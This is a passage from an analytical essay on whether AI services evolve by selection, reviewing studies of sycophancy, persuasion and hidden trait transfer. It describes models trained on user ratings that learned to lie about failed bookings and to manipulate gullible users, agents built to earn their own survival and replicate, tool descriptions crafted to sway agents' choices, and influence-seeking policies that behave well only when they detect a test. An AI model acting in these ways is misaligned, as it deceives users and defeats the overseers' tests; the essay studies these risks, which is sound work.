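Tierra is a clear counterexample to the claim that software must have an aim before it can spread at others' expense. But these cases don't show how often software without goals evolves to serve itself, because estimating that would also require counting the cases in which nothing happened. Lehman and colleagues asked researchers for surprising results and selected their stories from 90 submissions, so uneventful experiments had little chance of appearing. They suggest a survey of how often researchers in the field are surprised.

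*Computational Life* does include a count, but the result depended heavily on the programming language. The 40% figure comes from the ten-instruction language. In a version of the language Forth, a single byte can copy itself, and self-copiers took over almost every run within 1,000 rounds. In SUBLEQ, which has only one instruction, the shortest self-copier the researchers could write was 60 bytes long, and none arose by itself even after billions of executions.

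Changing the programming language was thus enough to move the outcome from almost always to never, in experiments that otherwise worked in much the same way. The market for AI services differs from all of these experiments by far more than that, so none of their percentages can be reliably applied to it. To get a figure for translation apps or legal-drafting tools, someone would have to count how often self-serving traits appear in those products and how often they spread.

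## Do today's AI services meet the conditions for selection?

Lewontin's three conditions (variation, heredity and differences in success) apply to a population, so we first have to decide what its members are, which is harder for software than for wheat. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic released one underlying model as two products in November 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 is on general sale. Claude Mythos 5.2 has fewer safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, and Anthropic restricts who can use it. Whether these are two variants or one depends on whether we count products or models.

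Selection could act on at least five kinds of unit. A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. A fine-tuned descendant is a model made by training an existing one further. A prompt is the text that tells a model what to do, and an agent skill is a packaged set of instructions, sometimes with code, that an agent loads for a particular job. A product line is a series of versions under one name. The smallest unit is a single behaviour, such as opening every answer with a summary.

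| Unit | What varies | What the next one inherits | What makes it more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The trained numbers | Everything, if a company copies the file | More servers running it |
| Fine-tuned descendants | The effects of further training | Most or all of the parent's weights | Developers choosing that parent |
| Prompts and agent skills | Wording, steps, attached code | Whatever text the next author keeps | People copying the text |
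| Product lines | Features, prices, default settings | Design decisions, customers, stored data | Sales and renewals |
| Single behaviours | Phrasing, habits, methods | Whatever survives training on earlier output | Developers keeping outputs that contain it |

### Variation

AI services vary. TecAdmin lists eight models that four companies released between 9 and 18 November 2026. There are far more open models, which anyone can download and modify. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) analysed 1.86 million models on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing them.

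However, the number of running copies is a poor guide to variation. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, a newsletter from the research institute Epoch AI, gives an upper estimate of nearly 2 billion AI agents that could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If all of them ran on the same ten models, there would be only ten variants for selection among weights, though the agents could still have millions of different prompts.

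Software can also change faster than organisms do. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that developers can rewrite and recombine an agent's components in almost any way, and that researchers already have automated methods for evolving prompts and the software around them.

### Heredity in families of open models

Developers on Hugging Face can record which model they started from, and Laufer and colleagues used these records to draw family trees of models. They treated each model's metadata, a structured description of details such as its licence, languages and task, as a stand-in for DNA. To compare two models, they counted the terms in each description, gave rare terms more weight, and calculated how closely the counts matched. Two other measures gave broadly the same results, as did repeating the analysis on model cards, which are longer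 documents.

Models from the same family resembled each other much more than random pairs did. But two models fine-tuned from the same parent resembled each other, on average, more than either resembled the parent. Random copying errors wouldn't produce this pattern. If a parent has ten traits and each child changes two at random, each child shares eight traits with the parent, but the siblings share only about 6.4 with each other, because the chance that both kept a given trait is 0.8 × 0.8. If both children instead change the same two traits in the same way, they still share eight with the parent but all ten with each other.

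Laufer and colleagues concluded that mutation in these families is fast and directed. The licence changed in 15% of about 320,000 parent-child pairs, and the task changed in 23%. Of the licence changes, 84% followed a single ordering, broadly from restrictive to more open licences. Descendants also listed fewer languages and drifted strongly towards English, and their model cards were about half as long as their parents'.

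Even with a 15% change rate, licences are still inherited to a large degree. If that rate held in every generation and no line ever changed back, about 44% of lines would have their original licence after five generations. Google tried to make inheritance more reliable by contract, and its licence for the Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a derivative to include a copy of the agreement. Descendants that changed licence most often switched to the Apache or MIT licences, which contain no such provision.

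Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect pressure from markets and from developers' habits. They may be right, but a change between parent and child models belongs to the transmission term in Price's equation, not the selection term. Developers who change the licences on their copies would shift the overall mix of licences even if every model had the same number of descendants. To detect selection, we would have to check whether openly licensed models attract more descendants than restrictively licensed ones.

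The study also measured what developers wrote about their models, not how the models behave. Some of the resemblance between siblings may come from shared tools, since fine-tuning software often fills in documentation automatically. About 30% of derivative models have cards that mention this.

A more direct reason to expect behaviour to be heritable is that fine-tuning starts from the parent's weights. One common method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), leaves those weights unchanged and adds a small trained correction. The correction's "rank" determines its size. For a 1,000 by 1,000 grid of weights, a rank-8 correction has 16,000 adjustable numbers, compared with a million in the grid itself.

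### Traits that pass through unrelated data

A model can also pick up a trait from another model's output when nobody intended it and nothing in the output mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure, which they largely followed in their own experiments:

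1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. They discard any answer that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining lists, without showing it the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student questions such as what its favourite animal is.

In some cases, the student answers "cat" far more often than before. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, but less consistently in open models. They did not observe it when the teacher and student had different base models.

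Nief and colleagues found that the effect in open models was fragile. It was strongest at intermediate LoRA ranks and disappeared when they retrained all the weights. It also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a model receives before the user's question. Before training, one student named the wolf in 8.9% of answers. After training at the best rank on numbers from a wolf-loving teacher, it did so in 50.4% of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, 19.9% with a different one, and 12.9% with none. A company that rewrites its system prompt between versions might therefore suppress an inherited trait without knowing it was there.

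The signal is concentrated in a small part of the data. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) describes earlier work by Schrodi and colleagues, who looked for the positions where teachers with different biases would choose different next tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). Training on those positions alone preserved the effect, and ignoring them weakened it. The paper's own measurements fit this finding, with five tokens in each training sequence carrying on average about 70% of the measured difference between biased and neutral teachers. A person reading lists of numbers is unlikely to notice these tokens.

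More data can make the effect stronger. Dong, Liu and colleagues repeated the procedure with 16 animals in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026). With 1,000 examples, the teacher's favourite stood out above every other animal for only 2 of the 16. With 40,000 examples, it did for 14. They also gave a teacher an "evil" system prompt and trained students on numbers it generated. Human judges rated 3.3% of a student's answers unsafe when it had an ordinary teacher, 11.7% after 10,000 examples from the evil teacher, and 38.0% after 40,000.

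Dong and colleagues also found transfer between model families, though it was often weaker and noisier. In one test, they told one of Alibaba's Qwen models that it was GPT. They then removed every mention of the name from Qwen's output and trained Google's Gemma on it. After 100,000 examples, Gemma ranked GPT first among the candidate identities.

These results don't contradict the finding about full retraining, because Dong and colleagues used LoRA for their students. Nief and colleagues retrained all the weights, but on datasets of 10,000 examples, so we don't yet know whether full retraining on much larger datasets would also transmit hidden traits. In every case, the researchers also gave the teacher a strong trait on purpose. A faint habit of an ordinary commercial model might not transfer at all.

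### When model output becomes training data

These experiments bear on AI services because developers routinely train new models on the output of old ones. Dong and colleagues call such data a standard part of post-training, the stage that turns a model trained on raw text into a usable assistant. Smaller models learn to imitate large models' answers, worked reasoning and records of completed tasks, a process called distillation.

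Companies can also distill models made by competitors. *Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) notes that distillation was important in training the Chinese company DeepSeek's language model, and that OpenAI alleges ChatGPT was a teacher. If so, DeepSeek's model may have acquired some of ChatGPT's behavior without inheriting any of its weights.

A single behaviour can meet Lewontin's conditions inside one company's training process. Suppose developers collect ten draft answers to each question, keep the best one, and train the next model on the answers they kept. If 30% of the drafts open with a summary but 50% of the kept answers do, the next model will probably open with a summary more often. The drafts vary, training provides heredity, and the developers' filter makes some drafts more successful than others. The developers might have kept those answers for their accuracy, in which case the summaries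 spread by hitchhiking, because they were more common in accurate answers.

Labs disclose little about their training data, so it is hard to say how much of it comes from earlier models. Labs collect some of this model output unintentionally, because people post AI-written text on the web.

### Differences in success

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into a single score, shows how the leading AI model has changed over time. Epoch AI found that OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, longer than any model since. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that, by Epoch's count, the lead then changed hands 17 times and the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

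That count dates from around July 2026, when Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported GPT-4's record. In November, *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a new record of 174 on the index. Fable 5.2 also overtook Google's Gemini 4 Carbon on a separate ranking, the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*.

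Turnover at the top of an index is only indirect evidence of selection, because the index measures test performance, not how many people use a model. A model can remain available long after it loses first place. TecAdmin reports that, according to Anthropic's documentation, Fable 5.2 will be retired no earlier than November 2027. That is a year after its release, or about seven times the median stay in the lead. A customer who moves from one Claude model to the next also stays with the same supplier. Models can therefore turn over rapidly even when there is very little turnover among product lines.

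The Hugging Face family trees come closer to counting offspring. IBM's Granite 3.1 model had 18 direct descendants, and its family grew to 147 models. Only two of the 18 had descendants of their own. Most of the 18 were compressed copies, which developers seldom build on. Some other lineages on the site reach nearly 40 generations.

However, the most used model isn't necessarily the one with the most descendants. The most downloaded model in the dataset was a detector for explicit images, while the image generator FLUX.1-dev had the most direct descendants. The detector may have more influence today, but FLUX.1-dev probably has a larger effect on what later models are like. So a trait that makes an AI service more widely used won't necessarily make it more widely copied.

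Hammond and colleagues consider gradient descent the most important selection pressure on today's leading AI systems. This procedure adjusts a model's weights step by step to improve its score on a training objective. Developers and users add another pressure when they discard or replace agents according to how well they perform after release, which Hammond and colleagues said in early 2025 could become more relevant. They also warn against equating selection with competition, which can occur even where nothing adapts.

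One of their case studies, an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes, applied selection to strategies while the models stayed the same. Groups of agents played a repeated game in which each could gain by being selfish but all did better by cooperating, and later generations could inherit successful strategies. Agents running on Claude kept cooperating at a rate of around 80 to 90%. Those on GPT-4 started at about 70% and cooperated less over time, and those on Gemini were often below 60%. The same rule for passing on strategies gave different results with different models, so we can't predict which behaviours a market will produce just from how it rewards services.

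### Agents that have to earn their own computing

Most AI services run because a customer or company pays for the computers. In February 2026, the developer Sigil Wen presented an experiment in removing that support (TBPN Digest, 2026). His project, Conway, gives an AI agent a cryptocurrency wallet that it can use to rent computers, buy web domains and pay for the model it runs on. The agent can also edit its own code and switch to a newer model.

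Conway's agent template, the Automaton, regularly checks its balance, cuts its spending when money is short, and stops running when the balance reaches zero, according to the cryptocurrency publication Bankless. The project's own description, in a copy of *Automaton* on the code-sharing site GitHub, calls it the first AI that can "earn its own existence, replicate, and evolve". As described, this single program meets all three conditions, since the agent can vary its code, pass it to copies, and keep running only while its income covers its costs.

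The few results available suggest that earning money is the hard part. samiopenlife (2026), a blog written in the voice of a self-funding agent, reports that over 79 days the agent earned about 2% of what it spent. Inverted Passion's *Asking agents to make money to survive* describes a smaller test, in which an agent with a budget of a million tokens completed five small jobs for a possible $10 tip. The client approved none of them, and the agent's turn ended with no income. *AI Agents as On-Chain Micro-Startups*, from the rival platform build or die, says that many of the platform's agents earn money, but the piece is an advertisement for the platform.

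An agent that covers 2% of its costs can't pay for offspring, and whoever supplies the other 98% still decides in practice whether it survives. These agents also aren't goal-free, because Conway's designers made survival an explicit aim. They do show that people will deliberately build such systems before there is good evidence that the systems can support themselves.

### The objection that heredity is too weak

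A sceptic could accept most of this evidence and still deny that AI services evolve in any useful sense. A plant's offspring resemble it because they inherit its genes, with occasional random errors. Engineers instead study the last version of a service, keep what they like, redesign the rest and retrain the model. Because engineers decide which traits last and what changes, the sceptic would call this product development rather than selection.

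The objection combines two claims, that heredity is weak and that variation is directed. Weak heredity slows selection but doesn't stop it. In the earlier example of three services, selection raised the average difficulty of leaving by 0.018 in one round. Suppose that after a redesign, each service keeps only a fraction h of its predecessor's distance from the average. The rise is then h × 0.018, so selection has a lasting effect unless h is zero. If h is 0.2, the average rises by 0.0036 per round, and it takes five rounds to match one round with perfect heredity, provided that new variation keeps the services as different as before.

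Directed variation doesn't break Lewontin's conditions either, because they don't depend on where new variants come from. A thought experiment on LessWrong, *What happens when AI agents become self-sustaining and begin to replicate?*, describes agents that pass lessons to their copies through "targeted self-reflection" instead of random mutation. One agent bids below the market rate and wins more work, so its descendants inherit the low bids. Another takes on jobs that are too hard and runs out of money. Both agents choose their strategies deliberately, but their incomes determine which strategy spreads.

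Directed variation changes who is responsible for the result. If engineers aim for the trait that customers reward, that trait increases faster than it would through selection alone. They can also cancel the increase by aiming against the trait, as in the example of the three services.

The objection is strongest for new base models. A lab usually starts training from fresh random weights, so a new model can resemble an old one only through its design, its training data or the old model's output. The objection fails for running copies of a finished model, because their weights are identical. But identical copies also lack the variation that selection needs, so selection can act only between different finished models.

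Fine-tuned descendants have both strong heredity and new variation, so the objection is much weaker for them. It is weaker still for prompts and agent skills, which people can copy word for word and then edit slightly. These also go through generations quickly. If people revise a set of prompts weekly and a lab trains a new base model yearly, there are about fifty generations of prompts for each generation of the model. Whether a single behaviour is passed on to a new model depends on how much of the old model's output developers use and how carefully they filter it.

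Product lines are a mixed case. A company may replace the model inside its legal-drafting service every few months, so that none of the weights from two years ago remain. But it will probably keep the customers' stored contracts, the connections to their other software and the default settings, because removing them would annoy customers. Those features can last through many new models, and they are also what makes the service hard to leave.

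## Which traits win users, sales and deployment?

Selection adds to the influence of AI services only if traits that increase influence also help a service win users, sales or deployment. Traits that win users don't always increase influence. For example, a travel app that praises every itinerary may gain users without changing anyone's travel plans.

Which traits win also depends on who is choosing. Most of the evidence comes from users rating chatbots, but in some experiments audiences choose between messages, and in others AI agents choose between tools.

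### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a case in which users' approval favoured a trait the company didn't want. An update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, made it noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI finished releasing the update on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later.

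OpenAI trains its chat models partly by scoring their responses with several reward signals and making high-scoring responses more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

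Users' approval favoured the update again when OpenAI tested it before release. In an A/B test, which compares versions by giving them to different people, those who tried the new version seemed to like it. The company's standard tests also looked good, though none of them measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. It later said this decision was wrong.

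*OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, The Decoder's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that a version labelled "HH" won the A/B tests because users came back more often. It also reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned against releasing this version, and that return rates had become a key measure of success at OpenAI.

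The model could become more agreeable without planning to please anyone, because agreeable responses got better ratings and a more agreeable version did better in testing. But OpenAI reversed the change within days, first by changing the system prompt and then by restoring the earlier model. It promised to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good and, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A reversal is harder once people have grown attached to a model, as some had by the time OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o altogether.

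### What training on ratings can produce

Five months before that update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what happens when developers train a model only on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They trained a small, already safety-trained model from Meta over several rounds, using other language models to play the users and supply the ratings.

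In one scenario, the model had to book a trip with a tool that returned an error, which the simulated user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when it admitted the error, so it learned to claim that the booking had gone through, or to talk the user out of travelling. In simulated therapy conversations, it learned to encourage drug use and theft when the user wanted encouragement.

Williams and colleagues then made only some of the therapy users exploitable, by giving them backgrounds that implied they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2% of the total, the model learned to recognise them and misbehave only with them. If it misbehaved in every conversation with such a user, a tester who read 30 random conversations would have a 55% chance of finding nothing wrong. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on published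 tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

The experiment shows what ratings can select for under bad conditions, but not how often this happens. Williams and colleagues built the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and they call one of their scenarios unrealistic. OpenAI also combines user ratings with other signals, though adding signals doesn't fully solve the problem. When the researchers used AI judges to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, this helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others.

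### How much flattery do users want?

Drexler warned in 2019 that AI advisers might compete by giving appealing advice rather than good advice. Several later experiments measured how appealing flattery is, and their results seem to conflict at first.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people preferred sycophantic responses in three experiments with 2,405 participants in the United States. In one experiment, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Across the experiments, participants rated the endorsing responses 9 to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers report a percentage for participants' stated likelihood of returning, it was 13% higher with endorsing responses.

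In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most like to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot received 54.6% of the choices, compared with 33.3% expected by chance. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best, but they were no more likely than others to say it gave the most useful advice.

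Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, got the opposite result. They gave 1,500 people decisions such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Before deciding, some participants talked to an ordinary chatbot, which was already sycophantic. It was 29 percentage points more likely to raise arguments that supported the person's initial leaning than arguments that didn't. Others talked to a version told to be more sycophantic, for which the gap was 59 points. People found this version less useful and less enjoyable. They were also less willing to use it again, though the evidence for this was weak.

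The results may differ because the studies made different comparisons. Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement with disapproval, and had no neutral chatbot because participants often took neutral answers as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared some flattery with a lot. People may prefer a moderately agreeable chatbot to either a critical one or one that always agrees. In Price's equation, the slope of growth against flattery would then be positive at low levels of flattery and negative at high ones, so selection would push services towards a moderate level and keep them there. The subject may also matter, because people may want more support over a quarrel than over an investment.

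Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be near the level of sycophancy people like best. They sent the same 60 opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear trend towards more sycophancy over time. If selection for sycophancy were strong and unopposed, newer models should be more sycophantic.

Training data also suggest that the pressure is weak. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined three collections of responses that people had ranked. The preferred responses were somewhat more validating on average, but ties were common, and the largest differences often occurred where agreeing with the user was appropriate. Training on such data therefore partly rewards correct agreement, though it may also reward some flattery.

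Instructions alone can greatly change how often an AI agrees with users. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) reports that, on one benchmark, an AI agreed with users' stated views 71.7% of the time without special instructions, 54.8% when instructed to put accuracy before agreement, and 89.5% when given strongly sycophantic instructions. A company that wants less flattery than its users reward can therefore get it without training a new model.

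### Does flattery increase influence?

Even if flattery wins users, a flattering chatbot may influence each user's decisions less than an ordinary one. Conlon and Schwardmann compared people who talked to a chatbot with a control group that made the same decisions without one. The ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings, so the choices of people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than in the control group. The more sycophantic version had no significant effect on this gap.

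Cheng and colleagues did find that, in live conversations, participants who talked to the endorsing chatbot felt about 25% more "in the right" than those who talked to the disapproving one, and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. There was no neutral comparison, so the endorsing chatbot may have hardened participants' views or the disapproving one may have softened them.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what it replaces. Someone who might have apologised after talking to a blunt friend may instead ask a flattering chatbot and not apologise. The chatbot has then changed the outcome by leaving their opinion unchanged.

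### When audiences choose the message

Persuasiveness is more directly connected to influence than flattery is. If a sales pitch persuades more customers, more purchases depend on what the AI wrote. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested what else changes when developers train a model to win over an audience. They use the title to mean competitive success that makes a model less aligned, which here means less truthful and safe.

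El and Zou used two small open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. In the sales task, the model received a real product description and wrote competing pitches. GPT-4o-mini then played 20 customers with different biographies, who commented on each pitch and chose one. El and Zou trained the model on the pitches that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. The election and social media tasks worked the same way, with candidates' biographies and news articles in place of product descriptions.

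The table gives results for the second version, which won more contests on average. "Wins" is the trained model's success rate against the same model before training, so 50% means no gain. The last two columns give the share of messages in which GPT-4o detected misrepresentation or disinformation.

| Task | Model | Wins | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.91% | 1.27% |
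| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Every trained model won more often, and false claims rose in five of the six rows. In one sales pitch, a watch case acquired a "soft and flexible silicone material" that the product description never mentioned. Populist rhetoric in the election messages rose too, from 26.7% to 29.9% for Qwen and from 23.0% to 25.0% for Llama. (The abstract's headline figures are more dramatic, but some of them pair a gain from one model or training method with a cost from another.)

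False claims can't explain all of the wins. Llama's sales pitches contained false claims in an extra 0.32% of cases, while its win rate rose by 5.93 percentage points. If GPT-4o's labels are accurate, the extra false claims could account for only about 5% of that gain, even if each one turned a certain loss into a certain win. The same calculation gives a maximum of about 42% for Qwen on social media, where false claims rose most. Llama became more successful on social media while making fewer false claims. In Llama's sales pitches, at least, most of the advantage must have come from something else, such as livelier writing. A developer could therefore filter the extra false claims out of those pitches, like any other hitchhiking trait, and keep most of the gain.

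The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated customers and voters by age, income and education instead of by biography, the trained models still won. Misrepresentation in sales still rose, by an average of 18% of its original level, and populism in elections rose by 19%. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly.

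The gain in persuasiveness carried over to people, at least for Llama's sales pitches. Participants saw pairs of descriptions and said which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate the simulation predicted. So a trait that increases influence can win in a fair comparison, although the advantage here was modest and participants only said what they might buy.

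### When AI agents choose tools

AI agents now make some of these choices. An agent that needs to convert currency, for example, may pick from a list of tools made by different developers. Under common standards such as the Model Context Protocol, it sees each tool's name, required inputs and description, and the developer can write anything in the description.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much a tool's description affects whether a model chooses it in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*. They took requests that each needed one tool, added a second tool that worked identically, and edited only the second tool's description. They also swapped the order of the two tools so that position wouldn't affect the comparison.

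One edit added that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and that agents should call it whenever possible. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%, a ratio of about 7.5 to 1. The ratio for the small model Qwen2.5-7B was 7.8 to 1. Combining several edits raised the ratio above 11 to 1 for both models. GPT-4.1 handled about as many requests correctly as it did with two unedited tools, so its users would have had little reason to notice the change.

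A developer can spread a tool this way by adding a single sentence. If other developers see that it works, they can copy it, and the boast becomes common. Once every tool has it, it gives nobody an advantage, but a developer who removes it while others keep it may lose most of their traffic.

A tool's position in the list had an effect of similar size. When both tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%. Qwen2.5-7B never used the second correctly. If a directory sorted its tools by past use, a tool with a lucky early lead would move to the top, be chosen most often and stay there, even if it were no better than the tool below it. Whoever orders the list would also have a lot of influence over which tools succeed.

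Claims of popularity had a smaller effect. GPT-4.1 used a tool 25% more than its rival when it was described as trusted by over 10,000 people, and 27% more when the number was 10 million. Since a thousandfold increase made almost no difference, a tool with a lead would gain little from advertising its exact size to GPT-4.1. Such claims barely changed how often Qwen2.5-7B used a tool.

### Do AI systems favour AI?

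*AI AI Bias* (2024) tested whether language models prefer items described by other language models. The models chose between products and between academic papers, with one description written by a person and the other by GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Because the AI descriptions might have been better, the researchers also asked human assistants to choose without knowing who wrote each description. They counted a preference as bias only if models chose the AI text more often than people did, which happened in most comparisons.

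Such a bias would give sellers a reason to have an AI write their descriptions, even if human customers have no such preference. AI writing services would then gain users because of how other companies' agents choose. El and Zou point out that if AI agents do the buying, training a seller on simulated customers will be realistic, because the real customers will also be models.

Some models also favour AI as a field. In *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026) asked models for advice on investments, studies, careers and start-ups, and AI featured in most of their lists of recommendations. Changing only a job's title to an AI-related one raised the salary models predicted by about 10%. This bias could bring money and workers into the whole field, but it wouldn't help one AI service beat another.

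A preference for the products of a model's own maker would do that. Neither study tested for it, but some edits in the tool experiment named a developer, which allows a rough check. GPT-4.1 used a tool 1.44 times as much as its rival when the description credited OpenAI, compared with 1.43 times for Google and 1.42 for Meta. Naming GPT-4.1's own maker therefore helped about as much as naming another famous developer. Among eight individual endorsers, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman had the largest effect, at 1.42 times, but with so many names that could easily be chance.

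Suppose a company's agents did favour its other products, such as a translation service with one equally good rival. The agents make a fifth of all choices between the two services, and people make the rest, choosing evenly. If the agents pick the company's service 60% of the time, it gets 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 52%, of all choices. Its share stays at 52% unless past use affects later choices, for instance because the extra income pays for improvements or because directories list popular services first. With that feedback, a small bias could grow into a large lead even if no service had the goal of spreading.

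### What laboratory contests leave out

The experiments compare options with similar prices and reliability, so they can't show how often a flattering or boastful service would lose to one that is cheaper or makes fewer mistakes. A hospital buying a translation service has to worry about errors that harm patients, and a pleasant tone won't make up for them. Chatbot users also consider usefulness. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people tended to ask for AI help with tasks where it later proved more useful to them, not with tasks where it pushed them further towards their initial leanings.

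Most of the contests also end before reputation can affect the outcome. El and Zou's participants never received the products, so they couldn't leave a bad review or return a watch case that turned out not to be silicone. El and Zou acknowledge that real users can check claims against what they know and punish fabrication, which might reduce the problem.

In the US, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits deceptive sales practices, and the invented silicone claim could well be illegal. Companies impose limits too. OpenAI's system rejected the job when El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on the election task, though they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

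Reputation and law work best when the customer can tell what went wrong, as when a buyer sees that a case isn't silicone. But Cheng and colleagues found that participants often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". People who mistake flattery for an impartial opinion won't complain about it, and a regulator would struggle to find a false statement to object to.

### How much of a service's success do these traits explain?

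None of these experiments measures what share of deployment success comes from flattery, persuasiveness or self-promotion. Cheng and colleagues' 13% is a difference in stated intentions between two chatbots, and the 7.5 to 1 ratio applies to tools that are otherwise identical. To estimate that share in the real market, researchers would also need to know how much services differ in these traits and in everything else customers care about.

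Suppose differences in flattery make monthly growth rates vary across services with a standard deviation of 1 percentage point, and all other causes, such as price and quality, independently add variation with a standard deviation of 5 points. Flattery then explains 1² / (1² + 5²), or about 4%, of the variance in growth. If all the leading services flatter to the same degree, flattery explains none of the variance in growth among them, however much customers like it.

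However, flattery can spread even if it explains only a small share of the variance in services' growth. The selection term in Price's equation depends on how growth varies with flattery. If price and quality are unrelated to flattery, a given effect of flattery on growth therefore raises average flattery just as fast in expectation when flattery explains 4% of the variance as when it explains all of it. In a market with ten services, luck would often reverse the rise in a given month, but a steady advantage would show over the years. So even if customers care more about price and reliability, flattery should still spread unless cheap and reliable services also tend to flatter less, or developers correct the trait themselves.

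AI companies already have data that could help show which traits win users. OpenAI's A/B tests, for example, record users' ratings, preferences and patterns of use for each model version. The company could measure how agreeable each version was and compare that with how often people came back.

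## Do influence-seeking patterns spread once they appear?

An influence-seeking pattern acts to increase its own influence, whereas a flattering chatbot can spread just because people like it. In Part II of *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that ordinary training could produce influence-seeking patterns by accident, and that these could come to dominate the systems they appear in unless competition or deliberate suppression stopped them.

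### Christiano's argument

Machine learning searches over a very large number of policies, or ways of deciding what to do in each situation. Training keeps and refines the policies that score well, and developers eventually deploy the result. Christiano expects this search, if progress continues, to reach policies that understand the world in detail and adapt their behaviour to achieve specific goals.

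Some of those policies might seek influence. They would score well too, because scoring well would get them through training and into use. A translation system that aimed to run on as many phones as possible would translate just as carefully in training as one that aimed only to translate each sentence well.

By itself, this only lets influence-seekers do as well as straightforward policies. If the two score the same, the selection term in Price's equation is zero, and selection doesn't change the influence-seekers' share. Their share then depends on how often training produces them in the first place. Christiano expects many because a wide variety of goals would lead a policy to seek influence, while only a narrow range of goals would match what its developers intended.

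Tests for good behaviour can favour influence-seeking policies over straightforward ones. If developers give more influence to systems that seem nice and straightforward, seeming that way becomes the best way to get influence. Suppose 1% of policies are influence-seekers. A test passes 90% of the straightforward policies, which sometimes fail through honest mistakes, and 99% of the influence-seekers, which detect the test and behave more carefully. Developers replace the policies that fail with copies of those that pass. Influence-seekers make up 2.6% of the population after ten rounds and 54% after fifty. If the test instead passes only 80% of influence-seekers, their share falls to 0.3% after ten rounds.

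The outcome therefore depends on whether the test rejects influence-seekers more often than it rejects honest systems. Christiano calls attempts to suppress influence-seekers "immune systems", and says they work only while the people running them have some advantage in knowledge over the influence-seekers. If AI systems become more sophisticated than people, the immune system will have to use AI as well, and that AI will come under the same pressure.

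None of this requires a single large model, because the search could equally consist of engineers adjusting and testing the parts of an automated company. Christiano grants that avoiding end-to-end optimisation, in which developers train a whole system at once for one final result, may help because people can then understand and control the parts better. But this mainly helps prevent influence-seeking patterns from arising. Once they exist, he thinks a messy, distributed economy gives them more opportunities. For example, a pattern that one company removes from its purchasing software might survive in another company's advice service.

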